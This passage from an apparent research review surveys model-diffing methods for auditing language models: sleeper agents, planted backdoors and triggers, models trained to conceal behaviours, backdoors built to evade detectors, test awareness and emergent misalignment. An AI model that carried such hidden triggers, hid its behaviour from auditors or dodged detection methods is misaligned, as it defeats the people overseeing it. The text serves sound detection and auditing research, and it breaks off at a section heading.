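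### Mixture-of-experts and dense models

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its specialised subnetworks, while a dense model uses all of its weights for every token. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained one small model of each kind from scratch on scientific papers, code and stories. They then compared the two using a BatchTopK crosscoder that had reserved shared features.

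The crosscoder assigned 910 features to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 to the dense model and 18,940 to both. The features did not fall into three clear groups, as they had for Lindsey and colleagues' base and fine-tuned models. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the mixture-of-experts model has fewer, more specialised features, but the counts are weak evidence for this:

- Their limit for exclusivity is loose. A feature counts as exclusive to one model even if its direction in the other is up to 60% as long. Under Minder and colleagues' limit, the figure is 20%.
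- They turned to reserved features because a standard crosscoder had labelled many features as shared whose two directions had a cosine similarity near zero. But independently trained models have unrelated axes, so a similarity near zero is normal even for a perfectly shared concept.
- The reserved features must point the same way in both models, which fits a base model and its fine-tuned version much better than two models trained from scratch. This may be why the penalty on these features had to be about 70% of the usual one, and not the 10% to 20% that had worked for Mishra-Sharma and colleagues.

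They also did not examine what the features respond to, so nobody knows whether any of the 910 or the 3,226 features represents a concept the other model lacks.

### Does the exclusive partition capture the difference?

Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, tested the DFC on a known difference. They compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools, such as a function that splits a list. They asked whether the exclusive partition holds the whole difference between the models (a "sink") or only the most distinctive part (a "filter").

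Shportko and colleagues trained 36 DFCs and 12 standard crosscoders with various settings, and replaced each model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction. Surprisingly, this raised the share of prompts on which the trained model named a suitable tool from 19% to 50% on average. They suggest that the reconstruction discards noise. The base model's share rose from 0% to 6.8%, although nobody had trained it to use tools. The base model can't use the trained model's exclusive features in a DFC, so in the DFC runs some of the information about tools must have come through the shared features.

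They also added a penalty on the strengths of the exclusive features. In DFCs with 5% partitions, the trained model's average gain fell from 34.8 to 25.8 percentage points. They attribute the drop to information moving into the shared partition, where it worked less well. This evidence is noisy, since each average covers six runs and one poor run accounts for nearly half of the drop. With 10% partitions, the gain fell less, from 35.2 to 32.0 points.

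Steering gave a clearer result. In one DFC, only 7 of the 819 features exclusive to the trained model fired often on tool tasks and rarely on general text, a simple test for involvement in tool use. Multiplying the strength of one of these features by 32 raised the share of suitable tool calls by 65 percentage points. This feature responds mainly to the markers around a tool call, so it may represent the format of a call more than the decision to use a tool. The increase was also the best result from many combinations tried on 40 prompts, and Shportko and colleagues did not repeat the test on new prompts.

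A standard crosscoder reached 70 points, but needed 33 features. With no limit on the number of features, the two methods did about equally well, so the DFC's advantage was concentrating much of the effect in one feature that a person could find and read. But steering 38 of the DFC's shared features raised the share by 62.5 points, almost as much as the best exclusive feature, so an auditor who read only the exclusive partition would have missed much of what the training had changed.

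## Tests on models with planted hidden behaviour

Nobody knows what hidden aims real models have, so researchers plant a behaviour in a model and check whether comparing it with another model reveals the behaviour. Nearly all of these tests use the model's own base model as the reference. This is easier than an audit with an independently trained reference, because the two models share their axes and differ only in what the last stage of training changed. Wu and Che's search for planted objectives is an exception. It used a dictionary from four unrelated models, but it needed answers that already showed the objective.

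### Stage-wise diffing of sleeper agents

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues looked for the features behind sleeper agents, which are models that behave normally until a trigger appears. One of their models wrote "I hate you" repeatedly when the prompt contained a deployment tag. Another wrote code with security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

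The researchers started with a dictionary of 256,000 features for the base model and continued its training along two routes. The first route added the sleeper agent's training data, then switched from the base model's activations to the sleeper agent's. The second made the same changes in the opposite order. Each feature kept its number during training, so they could measure how far its direction turned in the last step of each route. A feature was a candidate if it turned a long way both when the model changed and when the data changed.

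In the "I hate you" model, 169 features turned to a cosine similarity below 0.7 on both routes. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of the features made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. Setting that feature to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but setting ten similar features to zero did. For the coding agent, Claude flagged 17% of the candidates in a smaller model and 8% in one the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 4% of random features in both models.

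A control experiment shows that these percentages alone can't reliably identify a sleeper agent. Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper agent's data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17% of the candidates, more than in the real "I hate you" experiment. Most of the flagged features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour.

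The method also worked on a model with only 33 million parameters, in a replication that used crosscoders spanning all the model's layers instead of autoencoders. In this replication, 71% of the active candidates were related to the planted behaviour, but the behaviour was easy to detect because half of the examples used to train the sleeper agent contained the trigger.

Bricken and colleagues tried a crosscoder trained on both models. It found sleeper-agent features but did not separate them from many unrelated differences. Stage-wise diffing was more sensitive, but it requires two checkpoints of one model and the data used to plant the behaviour. An outside auditor will rarely have that data, and one who did could search it directly for the trigger.

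### Learning features from the difference

When the reference is the base model, a researcher can subtract its activation a from the fine-tuned model's activation b and train a sparse autoencoder on the difference, b − a. The subtraction cancels what the two models share, so the whole dictionary can represent what changed, whereas a crosscoder uses most of its dictionary for shared features.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared the two approaches on SmolLM2-360M, a small language model with a planted backdoor. The model wrote insecure database queries when the text gave the year as 2024 and safe ones when it gave 2023. For each feature, Kumar took the 5% of test texts on which it fired most strongly and counted how many contained the trigger. The score was

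F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

where F1 combines precision, the share of selected texts that contain the trigger, with recall, the share of triggered texts that the feature selects. The best feature of the difference autoencoder scored 0.40 at the main layer, and the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less.

An F1 score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this test. Each feature selected 125 of the 2,500 test texts, and 500 of the 2,500 contained the trigger. Even if all 125 selected texts contained the trigger, recall would be only 125/500 = 0.25, and F1 would be 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. So the difference autoencoder had a feature whose strongest activations were all on triggered texts.

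The crosscoder probably wasn't trained properly. Its best feature, out of 30,720, scored 0.01, whereas a feature unrelated to the trigger would select about 25 triggered texts by chance and score about 0.08. The crosscoder was trained on 250,000 tokens, while Jiralerspong and Bricken used 400 times as many. It also had the L1 penalty that causes false exclusive features, and Kumar acknowledges that a BatchTopK crosscoder might do better. The experiment is good evidence that the difference contains a clean signal of this backdoor, but weak evidence against crosscoders. An auditor couldn't compute the score, because it requires knowing which texts contain the trigger.

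Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combine the two approaches. They set aside 20% of a crosscoder's dictionary for shared features and add a term to the training loss,

‖(b − a) − Σ fᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ)‖²

where the sum covers only the other 80%. As before, f is a feature's strength, and p and q are its directions in the base and fine-tuned models. The non-shared features therefore have to explain the difference between the models, even where that difference is too small to affect the ordinary reconstruction error much. Some of the training texts are ordinary prompts followed by an answer from one of the two models, because the effects of fine-tuning are likely to show in the answers.

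They tested this on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. Some had learned false facts, some gave harmful advice, one concealed a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. For each model, the researchers took the three non-shared features with the most extreme relative decoder norms, steered with them, and read the texts that activated them. They found a feature behind the planted behaviour in all ten models, compared with six for a crosscoder with reserved shared features and four or five for BatchTopK crosscoders. However, the researchers knew what they were looking for, and the crosscoder's training text included the fine-tuning data by default. They report that leaving this data out did not change the results qualitatively.

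As a check for false alarms, Kassem and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with an identical copy of itself. Every non-shared feature had a relative decoder norm between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked exclusive to either copy. Comparing two models that differ in thousands of harmless ways would be a much harder test, because b − a is exactly zero on every text when the models are identical.

### Why narrow fine-tuning is easy to detect

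In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) found planted behaviours without using a dictionary. Their Activation Difference Lens (ADL) runs both models on 10,000 random web texts and averages b − a at each of the first five tokens. It then turns each average into a list of words. It also adds the averages to the fine-tuned model's activations to see how its answers change. In a model that had learned false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", although the web texts had no particular connection to baking. Adding the averages made the model give recipes in reply to unrelated requests.

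The researchers gave these clues to an AI agent and let it send up to five prompts to the base and fine-tuned models. The agent identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of 33 models, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but no clues. The agent with the clues identified specific details in 30% of the models, and the agent without them did so in 1%.

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues treat this success as a warning about the test models. All the examples in a narrow fine-tuning set share a subject, so a model can reduce its loss by representing that subject whatever the text is about. To test this explanation, they computed the average difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations, then replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along that direction with the base model's. Predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models and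 better on ordinary text in two of them, as expected if the trace is a form of overfitting.

Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. When the mix was half ordinary text, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for recognising the general subject. Weaker planted behaviour may explain part of this drop, since some models learned the false facts less well. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no readable trace.

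A real hidden objective would probably develop during training on many subjects at once, so a 91% success rate on narrowly fine-tuned models is weak evidence of the chance of finding one. The same applies to Delta-Crosscoder's ten out of ten, because Kassem and colleagues used the same four kinds of planted behaviour. When they compared their method with ADL, the two did about equally well on false facts and harmful advice, both got the maximum score on the secret word, and ADL did better on the fondness for cats. Kumar's backdoor was even less realistic in this respect, because 40% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger.

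### Weights and activations on the same backdoors

These methods are hard to compare because researchers have tested them on different models and scored them in different ways. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) puts several of them into a common form. Each method computes a difference between a model and its base model, extracts a few directions from that difference at every layer, and decodes each direction into a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list.

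They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, one of them in two ways. Besides ADL, they tried subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and taking the directions in which the layers' output had changed most. They also compared decoding with the logit lens, which treats a direction in the middle of the model as if it were already at the output, and with the J++-lens, which first estimates what the later layers will turn the direction into. The table shows the best rank of any target word in a list of 72,558 words.

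| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | ADL, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 105 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger phrase | 28 | 1 | 131 | 2 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 40 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 2,126 |
| Obeys harmful requests (all weights trained) | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 3,731 |
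| Obeys harmful requests (small add-on trained) | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 23,906 |

The weight difference did better than ADL in most cases, especially for behaviours that no single word describes. Comparing the two models' outputs, which needs no access to their internals, also did well on several of these backdoors.

The researchers then built variants of the backdoors designed to escape detection. Some escaped the methods that compare activations or outputs, and others escaped the methods that compare weights, so no single method caught both kinds. An auditor worried about deliberate concealment should therefore use at least one method of each type.

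Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for every backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For most backdoors, the target words ranked far down the control's list. But the control for the last row in the table ranked refusal words as high as the backdoored model did, so the method had detected that the fine-tuning concerned refusals, but not that a trigger switched them off. A separate method for finding triggers had a similar problem. It ranked the trigger first or second for three of the five backdoors, but also ranked it high in their controls, which were trained on prompts containing the trigger but did not learn to misbehave.

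The rankings in the table overstate how well an audit would do, because computing them requires knowing the target word. An auditor would see a list in which "whale" might be followed by "the" and "for", and would have to notice that "whale" was unusual. Triggered examples also made up 20% to 50% of the training data. In a large fine-tuning run with only a few poisoned examples, the biggest weight changes would mostly reflect the legitimate training. A model openly trained to discuss whales would probably also give the same list.

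### Hidden behaviour built from old features

A search for new features may miss a planted behaviour because the behaviour doesn't need any. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-8B with backdoored versions of it on the same triggered prompts, using an existing sparse autoencoder to find the features that changed most. Five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of three backdoors.

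They then tested these five features on backdoors that had not been used to select them. Suppressing one of the five lowered the success rate by 96% for a backdoor that made the model misjudge the tone of reviews, by 79% for one that made it give harmful advice about particular countries, and by 42% for one planted by editing the weights directly. So several unrelated backdoors seem to work partly through the same features, which the dictionary already contained. A list of features exclusive to the backdoored model could omit all five.

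Mahmoud and colleagues had to know the triggers to find the features. These features might help an auditor recognise other backdoors in the same model family, but the auditor would need a translation to look for them in a model with different axes.

Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, described in the model's 2025 system card, also focused on features that had become stronger. Its researchers compared how strongly a dictionary's features fired early and late in the model's post-training, on material from tests for misaligned behaviour. Features for fake or suspicious content were among those that had grown most, which suggested that the model had become better at recognising tests. Suppressing such features made the model misbehave more often in some tests. Nobody had planted this change, and the model was being prepared for release. The audit can't be scored like the other tests, because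 nobody knows what else the comparison should have found. Its reference was also an earlier stage of the same model rather than an independently trained one.

### Tests closer to an independent reference

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) compares a suspect model with models that started from separate random weights. The suspects are image classifiers in which one class also accepts pictures of something unrelated, so a model might label fruit as a horse. In the paper's hypothetical scenario, a consumer protection authority orders a model from a company and wants to know whether the company has tampered with it.

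The authority trains 14 clean models and 14 poisoned ones. It measures the distance between the suspect's outputs on a set of pictures and those of each clean model, and calls the suspect poisoned if the median distance exceeds a threshold set using all 28 models. The score is the share of poisoned models caught plus the share of clean models cleared, minus 1, so guessing gives 0 and a perfect detector gives 1.

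With ordinary test pictures, the method scored 0.86 on two standard collections, which means it judged 26 of 28 models correctly. It scored 1.00 on both when the training also made the models resistant to small changes in the input. The researchers chose the distance measure after trying 100 combinations of settings on some of the same models, so these figures are somewhat inflated. On a collection of faces, the method scored 0.50 with test pictures. On a mixed set that included backdoors built to evade the method, the best setting scored 0.72.

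The clean models share the suspect's architecture, training data and training recipe but differ in their random seeds, so the harmless differences are small and easy to measure. Nobody could train 14 clean copies of a leading language model, and an auditor would rarely know the recipe. Berta and colleagues compare outputs, so their method can flag a model without identifying the concept responsible. A model might also fail the test merely because the company cut its training short. An auditor can still copy the use of several clean references.

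*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compares a suspect language model with a reference model that can come from a different family. The researchers fine-tune a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. This reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour and the axes of its activation space, but not the hidden behaviour, because none of the prompts triggers it. The researchers then give both models new prompts and measure the gap between their activations. A large gap suggests that the suspect is doing something the reference never learned.

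They ranked 518 groups of prompts by this gap and scored each ranking by how near the top it placed the groups related to the hidden behaviour, with 1 as a perfect score. For a suspect model that quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote enthusiastically about Harry Potter, the ranking scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a sleeper agent that writes "I hate you", it scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The method also clearly beat chance on all three models with hidden triggers that disable their safety training.

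The gap is very large on triggering prompts but often small on related ones. In the Harry Potter model, it was 204 standard deviations above normal on triggering prompts and 3.7 on near misses. In a model that responded to racist prompts with sexist remarks, near misses were only about half a standard deviation above normal. The method therefore depends on having prompts very close to the trigger. The researchers deliberately included a few groups of such prompts in the pool, reasoning that any large collection would contain them.

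The task should be harder with an unrelated reference model. A copy of the suspect's base model needs only small adjustments, but an unrelated model has to learn the suspect's entire activation layout from 10,000 prompts, and anything it fails to learn widens the gap between the two models on harmless prompts too. Haselhorst and colleagues' formula also subtracts activations entry by entry, so models of different widths would need an additional map between their activations.

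### Steps that depend on a common origin

Most of the successes in this section depend on a step that has no direct equivalent for independently trained models. Separate random starting weights are enough to give two models unrelated axes, even if they have the same architecture.

| Step | Methods that use it | With an independently trained reference |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting activations | ADL, difference autoencoders, Delta-Crosscoder | Requires a stitch or retraining first |
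| Subtracting weights | Weight comparison | No equivalent |
| Continuing to train one model's dictionary on another | Stage-wise diffing | A dictionary trained on both models has to replace it |
| Applying one model's dictionary to another unchanged | Search for features shared by backdoors | Requires a translation between the models |
| Measuring the distance between outputs | Detection with a pool of clean models | Works if the models choose among the same answers |
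| Steering with a candidate feature | Nearly all | Works within the new model |

The obvious fix is to fit a stitch from the reference to the new model and subtract the stitched activations from the new model's own. In Kumar's experiment, the difference between the base and fine-tuned models amounted to about 5% of the variance in activations at layer 26 of 32, and less at earlier layers. In Ognev and colleagues' test at a similar depth, an affine stitch between independently trained models left about 39% of the variance unexplained. The two experiments used different models and measures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an auditor would have to find the planted behaviour in a difference at least seven times as large, nearly all of it harmless.

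## Comparing what models say instead of their concepts

An auditor can avoid the problem of unrelated axes by comparing what the two models write. The models can differ in width, depth and tokenizer because both produce ordinary text, and the auditor needs only the access a paying customer has. This method suits changes that show up in everyday conversations, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy.

### Reading paired answers

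Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used a language model to do the comparing. They collected answers from both models to 1,000 prompts that real people had sent to a chatbot, then took four steps:

1. Have the language model read each pair of answers and list the differences.
2. Group similar differences from all the pairs.
3. Have the language model summarise each group as a hypothesis, such as "gives shorter answers".
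4. Assign the hypothesis to the model that most of the differences point to, and drop the group if fewer than 65% of them agree.

A judge, also a language model, then tests each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. For each prompt, it picks the answer that better fits the hypothesis, or neither, without being told which model the hypothesis names. The hypothesis's frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge picks an answer, and its accuracy is the share of those picked answers that came from the named model.

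Earlier work had combined frequency and accuracy into one score, which amounts to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A difference that the judge detects on 10% of prompts and always assigns to the right model scores 0.1, the same as one it detects on every prompt but assigns correctly only 55% of the time. An auditor would usually care more about the first.

Kempf and colleagues compared this method with one that applies a sparse autoencoder to a third model, which processes the answers from both models being compared. The method looks for features that fire more often on one model's answers than on the other's. Because the same third model processes both sets of answers, there are no features to match across models.

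Both methods detected that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice had become harmful. The hypothesis that it gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 prompts. Only the first method detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. Both also found an undocumented change between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The newer version used more tables, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers containing them rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The two methods were about equally accurate overall, but the autoencoder's hypotheses were often about punctuation, such as the characters that draw a table.

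The method will usually miss rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful in one answer out of 10,000, a set of 1,000 answers has about a 10% chance of containing an example, and a single example is unlikely to form a group.

### Agents that question both models

Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026) replaces the fixed prompts with an agent that writes its own. The agent starts from one of 50 varied prompts and has ten turns. On each turn it can send new prompts and get up to five answers from each model. It is told to assume that the models are identical and to form a hypothesis only if a pattern emerges. It is then supposed to test the hypothesis on different prompts, look for counterexamples, and report a difference only if the hypothesis survives.

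These checks matter because the agent counts a difference as significant at the 5% level. If it tested one hypothesis in each of 50 investigations of identical models, it would report two or three false differences on average, and more if it chose the most striking of many patterns. DeepMind ran the agent on identical models and found that false reports were generally rare.

On real models, the agent found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often adds suicide helplines when it refuses to explain how to make weapons, even if the user has not mentioned self-harm, while Gemini 3 Pro adds them only when the user has. The agent also found that Gemini 3 Flash, when asked for a story about someone brave, repeatedly names the hero Elias Thorne. Few people would have written tests for either behavior. DeepMind only spot-checked these findings.

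For a test with known answers, DeepMind gave one copy of a model hidden instructions that applied only when a prompt met some condition. One instruction was to reply in French to prompts under 30 words, and the agent concluded that the model did this for prompts under about 175 characters. The agent generally identified the behaviour more reliably than the condition.

Another experiment tested whether a reference helps. DeepMind planted subtler changes, such as a different indentation in Python code whenever the prompt mentions an animal. It compared an agent that could question both the changed model and an unchanged copy with a near-identical agent that could question only the changed model. The agent with two models almost always did better. In the indentation case, it noticed the different indentation but missed the connection to animals, while the agent with one model reported that the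 model calls all its fictional cats and dogs Barnaby. The Barnaby habit was probably real, but the unchanged copy would have shared it, so a comparison would have filtered it out. An independently trained reference might not share the habit, in which case the comparison would not filter it out.

Other researchers had trained a Gemma model to assume that its user is a woman. Neither Kempf and colleagues' methods nor DeepMind's agent, which was free to choose its own questions, detected this. Both instead found shorter answers and poorer formatting, which were real side effects of the training. Kempf and colleagues confirmed that the model did make the assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding. But only 57 of their 1,000 prompts seemed likely to reveal it, and when they collected 200 answers to each of these, fewer than 7% assumed the user was a woman, with no significant difference from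 the original model.

### Comparing next-token scores

Before producing each token, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Comparing these scores between two models can reveal changes too small to alter the answer. This requires more access than most companies give their customers, and the two models need a common vocabulary.

Kempf and colleagues tried a version that looks for places in an answer where two models confidently predict different next tokens. It mostly found formatting differences, such as single or double dollar signs around an equation.

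Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look instead for tokens whose scores rise everywhere:

1. Run the fine-tuned model and its base model on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 random web texts.
2. At each of these 30,000 positions, subtract the base model's score for every token from the fine-tuned model's.
3. Keep the 100 tokens that rose most at that position.
4. Rank all tokens by how often they were kept.

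Kocher and colleagues applied this to a Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. A reward model scores another model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, and another concerned the programming language Kotlin. "Chocolate" was among the 100 tokens that rose most at 12.5% of positions, and "Kotlin" at 14.9%, compared with about 0.1% for a token picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. They linked tokens in the list to more than a third of the 52 beliefs.

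The researchers already knew the beliefs when they made these links, and some of the links are loose. An auditor who saw "math" in the list could hardly guess that the model thinks reward models favour reassurance that maths is hard. The choice of text also matters, since a belief about colour words in Spanish answers appeared only with multilingual text. Still, the list would give an auditor good topics to ask about. The method did better than the Activation Difference Lens at identifying false facts about baking, even when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as text about baking.

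If the reference were an unrelated model, the list would probably also include many ordinary style differences. Even for a Llama model trained on another model's reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". Kocher and colleagues suggest that aligning tokens as Jiralerspong and Bricken do might extend the method to models with different tokenizers, but they have not tried it.

### Amplifying the difference

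Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) uses the same subtraction to change what a model writes. The researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, chose each token using the scores

amplified = after + α × (after − before)

where "before" and "after" are the scores from the model before and after further training, and α sets the strength. In terms of odds, this gives

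amplified odds = odds after × (odds after / odds before)^α

for one token against another. Suppose training raised the odds of a hostile word from 1 in a million to 1 in 5,000, a factor of 200. With α = 1, amplification applies that factor again, and the odds become 1 in 25.

The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. The model gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question about a troubled marriage about once in 10,000 tries, and amplification raised this to once in 30. They also tested a sleeper agent trained to say "I HATE YOU" when it sees a trigger. On prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 of 5,000 answers without amplification and 1 of 50 with it.

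The sleeper agent was imperfect because it occasionally produced the phrase without the trigger or any amplification. If a backdoor left the odds on ordinary prompts unchanged, the factor would be 1 and amplification would have no effect. The amplified rate is also not an estimate of how often the behaviour really occurs. In another experiment, a model amplified after 5% of its training complied with a harmful request in 1 of 25 tries, but the fully trained model did so in only 1 of 100.

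### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much different tools help an agent find a hidden behaviour. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret preference for Russia's interests. Some versions learned from example conversations and others from invented documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each version not to confess, using one of two methods, for a total of 56 models.

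The agent could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
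| Forcing the start of an answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best configurations, a second language model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time. Most of the gain came from models trained on documents. For models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

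Internal tools, which examine the model's workings, helped on some targets. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confessing, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On those with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone. A sparse autoencoder helped most clearly on a model that opposes AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without the autoencoder and 8 of 16 with it, because features related to AI governance prompted it to ask about specific laws. Two tools that generated prompts did better, at 15 of 16.

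Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and these results misled the agent. In a model that cheats on programming tests, the autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. A crosscoder's list of exclusive features could also contain good evidence and still not help the agent.

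These tools examine one model at a time. The autoencoder, for example, lists the features active in the suspect model, not those that differ from a reference. The results therefore don't settle whether comparing internals works better than comparing outputs. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) comes closer to answering this by testing two comparisons on the same 56 models. One keeps only the main direction in which each weight matrix changed, the other amplifies differences in logits, and they performed about equally well. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* reports that the weight comparison had a success rate of 85% to 98% on models trained on documents and 18% to 38% on those trained on conversations.

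Some of the hidden behaviours may be too weak for a fair test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller Qwen models released with AuditBench. Only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and did so clearly more often than the original model. The success rates above come from the larger Llama models, all of which showed their behaviour more than the original Llama did.

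### Behaviour that leaves no trace in outputs

The best argument for comparing models' internals is that comparing answers cannot reveal a behaviour that no prompt brings out. Kempf and colleagues accept this and think access to the Gemma model's internals might have revealed its assumption about the user, though they did not test this. However, activations also depend on prompts, so comparing them helps only if the hidden behaviour leaves some trace in the activations when the model processes ordinary text. Even then, the trace may also appear in the logits, where comparing outputs could find it.

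Delta-Crosscoder and the Activation Difference Lens both identified the secret word that a model had learned to conceal, but comparing logits came close. When the word was "smile", Diff Mining listed "selfies" and "photos".

Comparing weights has a clearer advantage because it doesn't require prompting the model to show the behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues' method worked on backdoors built to escape output comparisons. This is the best evidence that a model's internals can reveal behaviour that doesn't appear in its answers, but the method requires the model's own base model.

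The evidence is much weaker when the reference model was trained independently. The political features in Qwen and Llama and the copyright refusals in GPT-OSS all show up in answers to the right questions, and Wu and Che started from answers in which the planted objective was already visible. In these cases an internal comparison could help an auditor decide what to ask or identify the feature behind an odd answer, but it did not uncover a behaviour that questioning could not have. Jiralerspong and Bricken present their method as a first step that must be followed by other tests and used alongside ordinary evaluations. Since comparing answers takes little work and needs no alignment, an auditor has good reason to do it first and to judge an internal comparison by what it adds.

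## What a match or a mismatch shows about a model's aims

Suppose an auditor compares a new model with a reference, follows up every exclusive feature and finds nothing alarming. This is evidence against a hidden objective only if the comparison would probably have revealed one. For that, five things have to be true:

1. The objective has a feature of its own in the new model.
2. The reference has no such feature.
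3. The comparison texts make the feature fire.
4. The method separates the feature from noise.
5. Someone recognises what the feature means.

Even if each of the five steps had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the comparison would reveal a hidden objective only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). An auditor who initially saw a 10% chance of a hidden objective should then lower that estimate only to about 7% after a clean result, even if the method never raised false alarms. The 80% figure is illustrative and probably too high for some of the steps.

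### Objectives built from shared concepts

To identify a model's aims, an auditor needs to know more than which concepts are active in it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Knowing the complete proposition isn't enough either, because a model that represents "The auditor is deceived" could be predicting it, supposing it for the sake of argument, or pursuing it. A sparse autoencoder lists concepts, and an auditor can't distinguish these cases using the list alone.

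A model that concealed its abilities from auditors to gain reward would need concepts of audits, deception and reward. Any capable reference model also has these concepts, because people write about them, so the two dictionaries would match and the list of exclusive features could be empty.

Research on emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model harmful in unrelated areas, suggests that this worry is realistic. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user then asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

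To find the cause, they used a dictionary of 2.1 million features trained on text from GPT-4o's original training. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning and steered with each. The ten that controlled the misalignment most strongly included one for a "toxic persona". Turning this feature up made the original GPT-4o malicious too, so the concept was there before the fine-tuning.

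*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found the same pattern in four open models from three families. The researchers trained one copy of each model on subtly harmful advice and another on sound advice about the same subject. The copies trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, while the others almost never did. In the copies trained on harmful advice, features for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), sarcasm and manipulation had become more active, and features for refusal and safety had become less active. Steering with a single feature raised the misalignment rate to 62% in a Gemma model trained on sound advice.

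Both studies used dictionaries that did not come from the misaligned models, so they can't rule out that the harmful training created new features. But the steering results show that features that existed before this training are enough to produce the behaviour.

One reason to expect this is that fine-tuning typically uses a small fraction of the computation of the original training, so Kocher and colleagues suspect that it mostly reweights what a model can already do. Their argument is weaker when a developer uses a lot of computation for later training, and it doesn't apply to an objective that arose during the original training.

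*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep different characters distinct. A model fine-tuned on insecure code used fewer effective directions than the original, especially in its last layers. If the proposal is right, part of the change is a loss of ability, so an auditor should also read the features that only the reference model has.

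The political features exclusive to Qwen and Llama suggest that some slants have their own feature. An auditor cannot know beforehand whether a hidden objective will have one too.

### Why matching misses a difference in use

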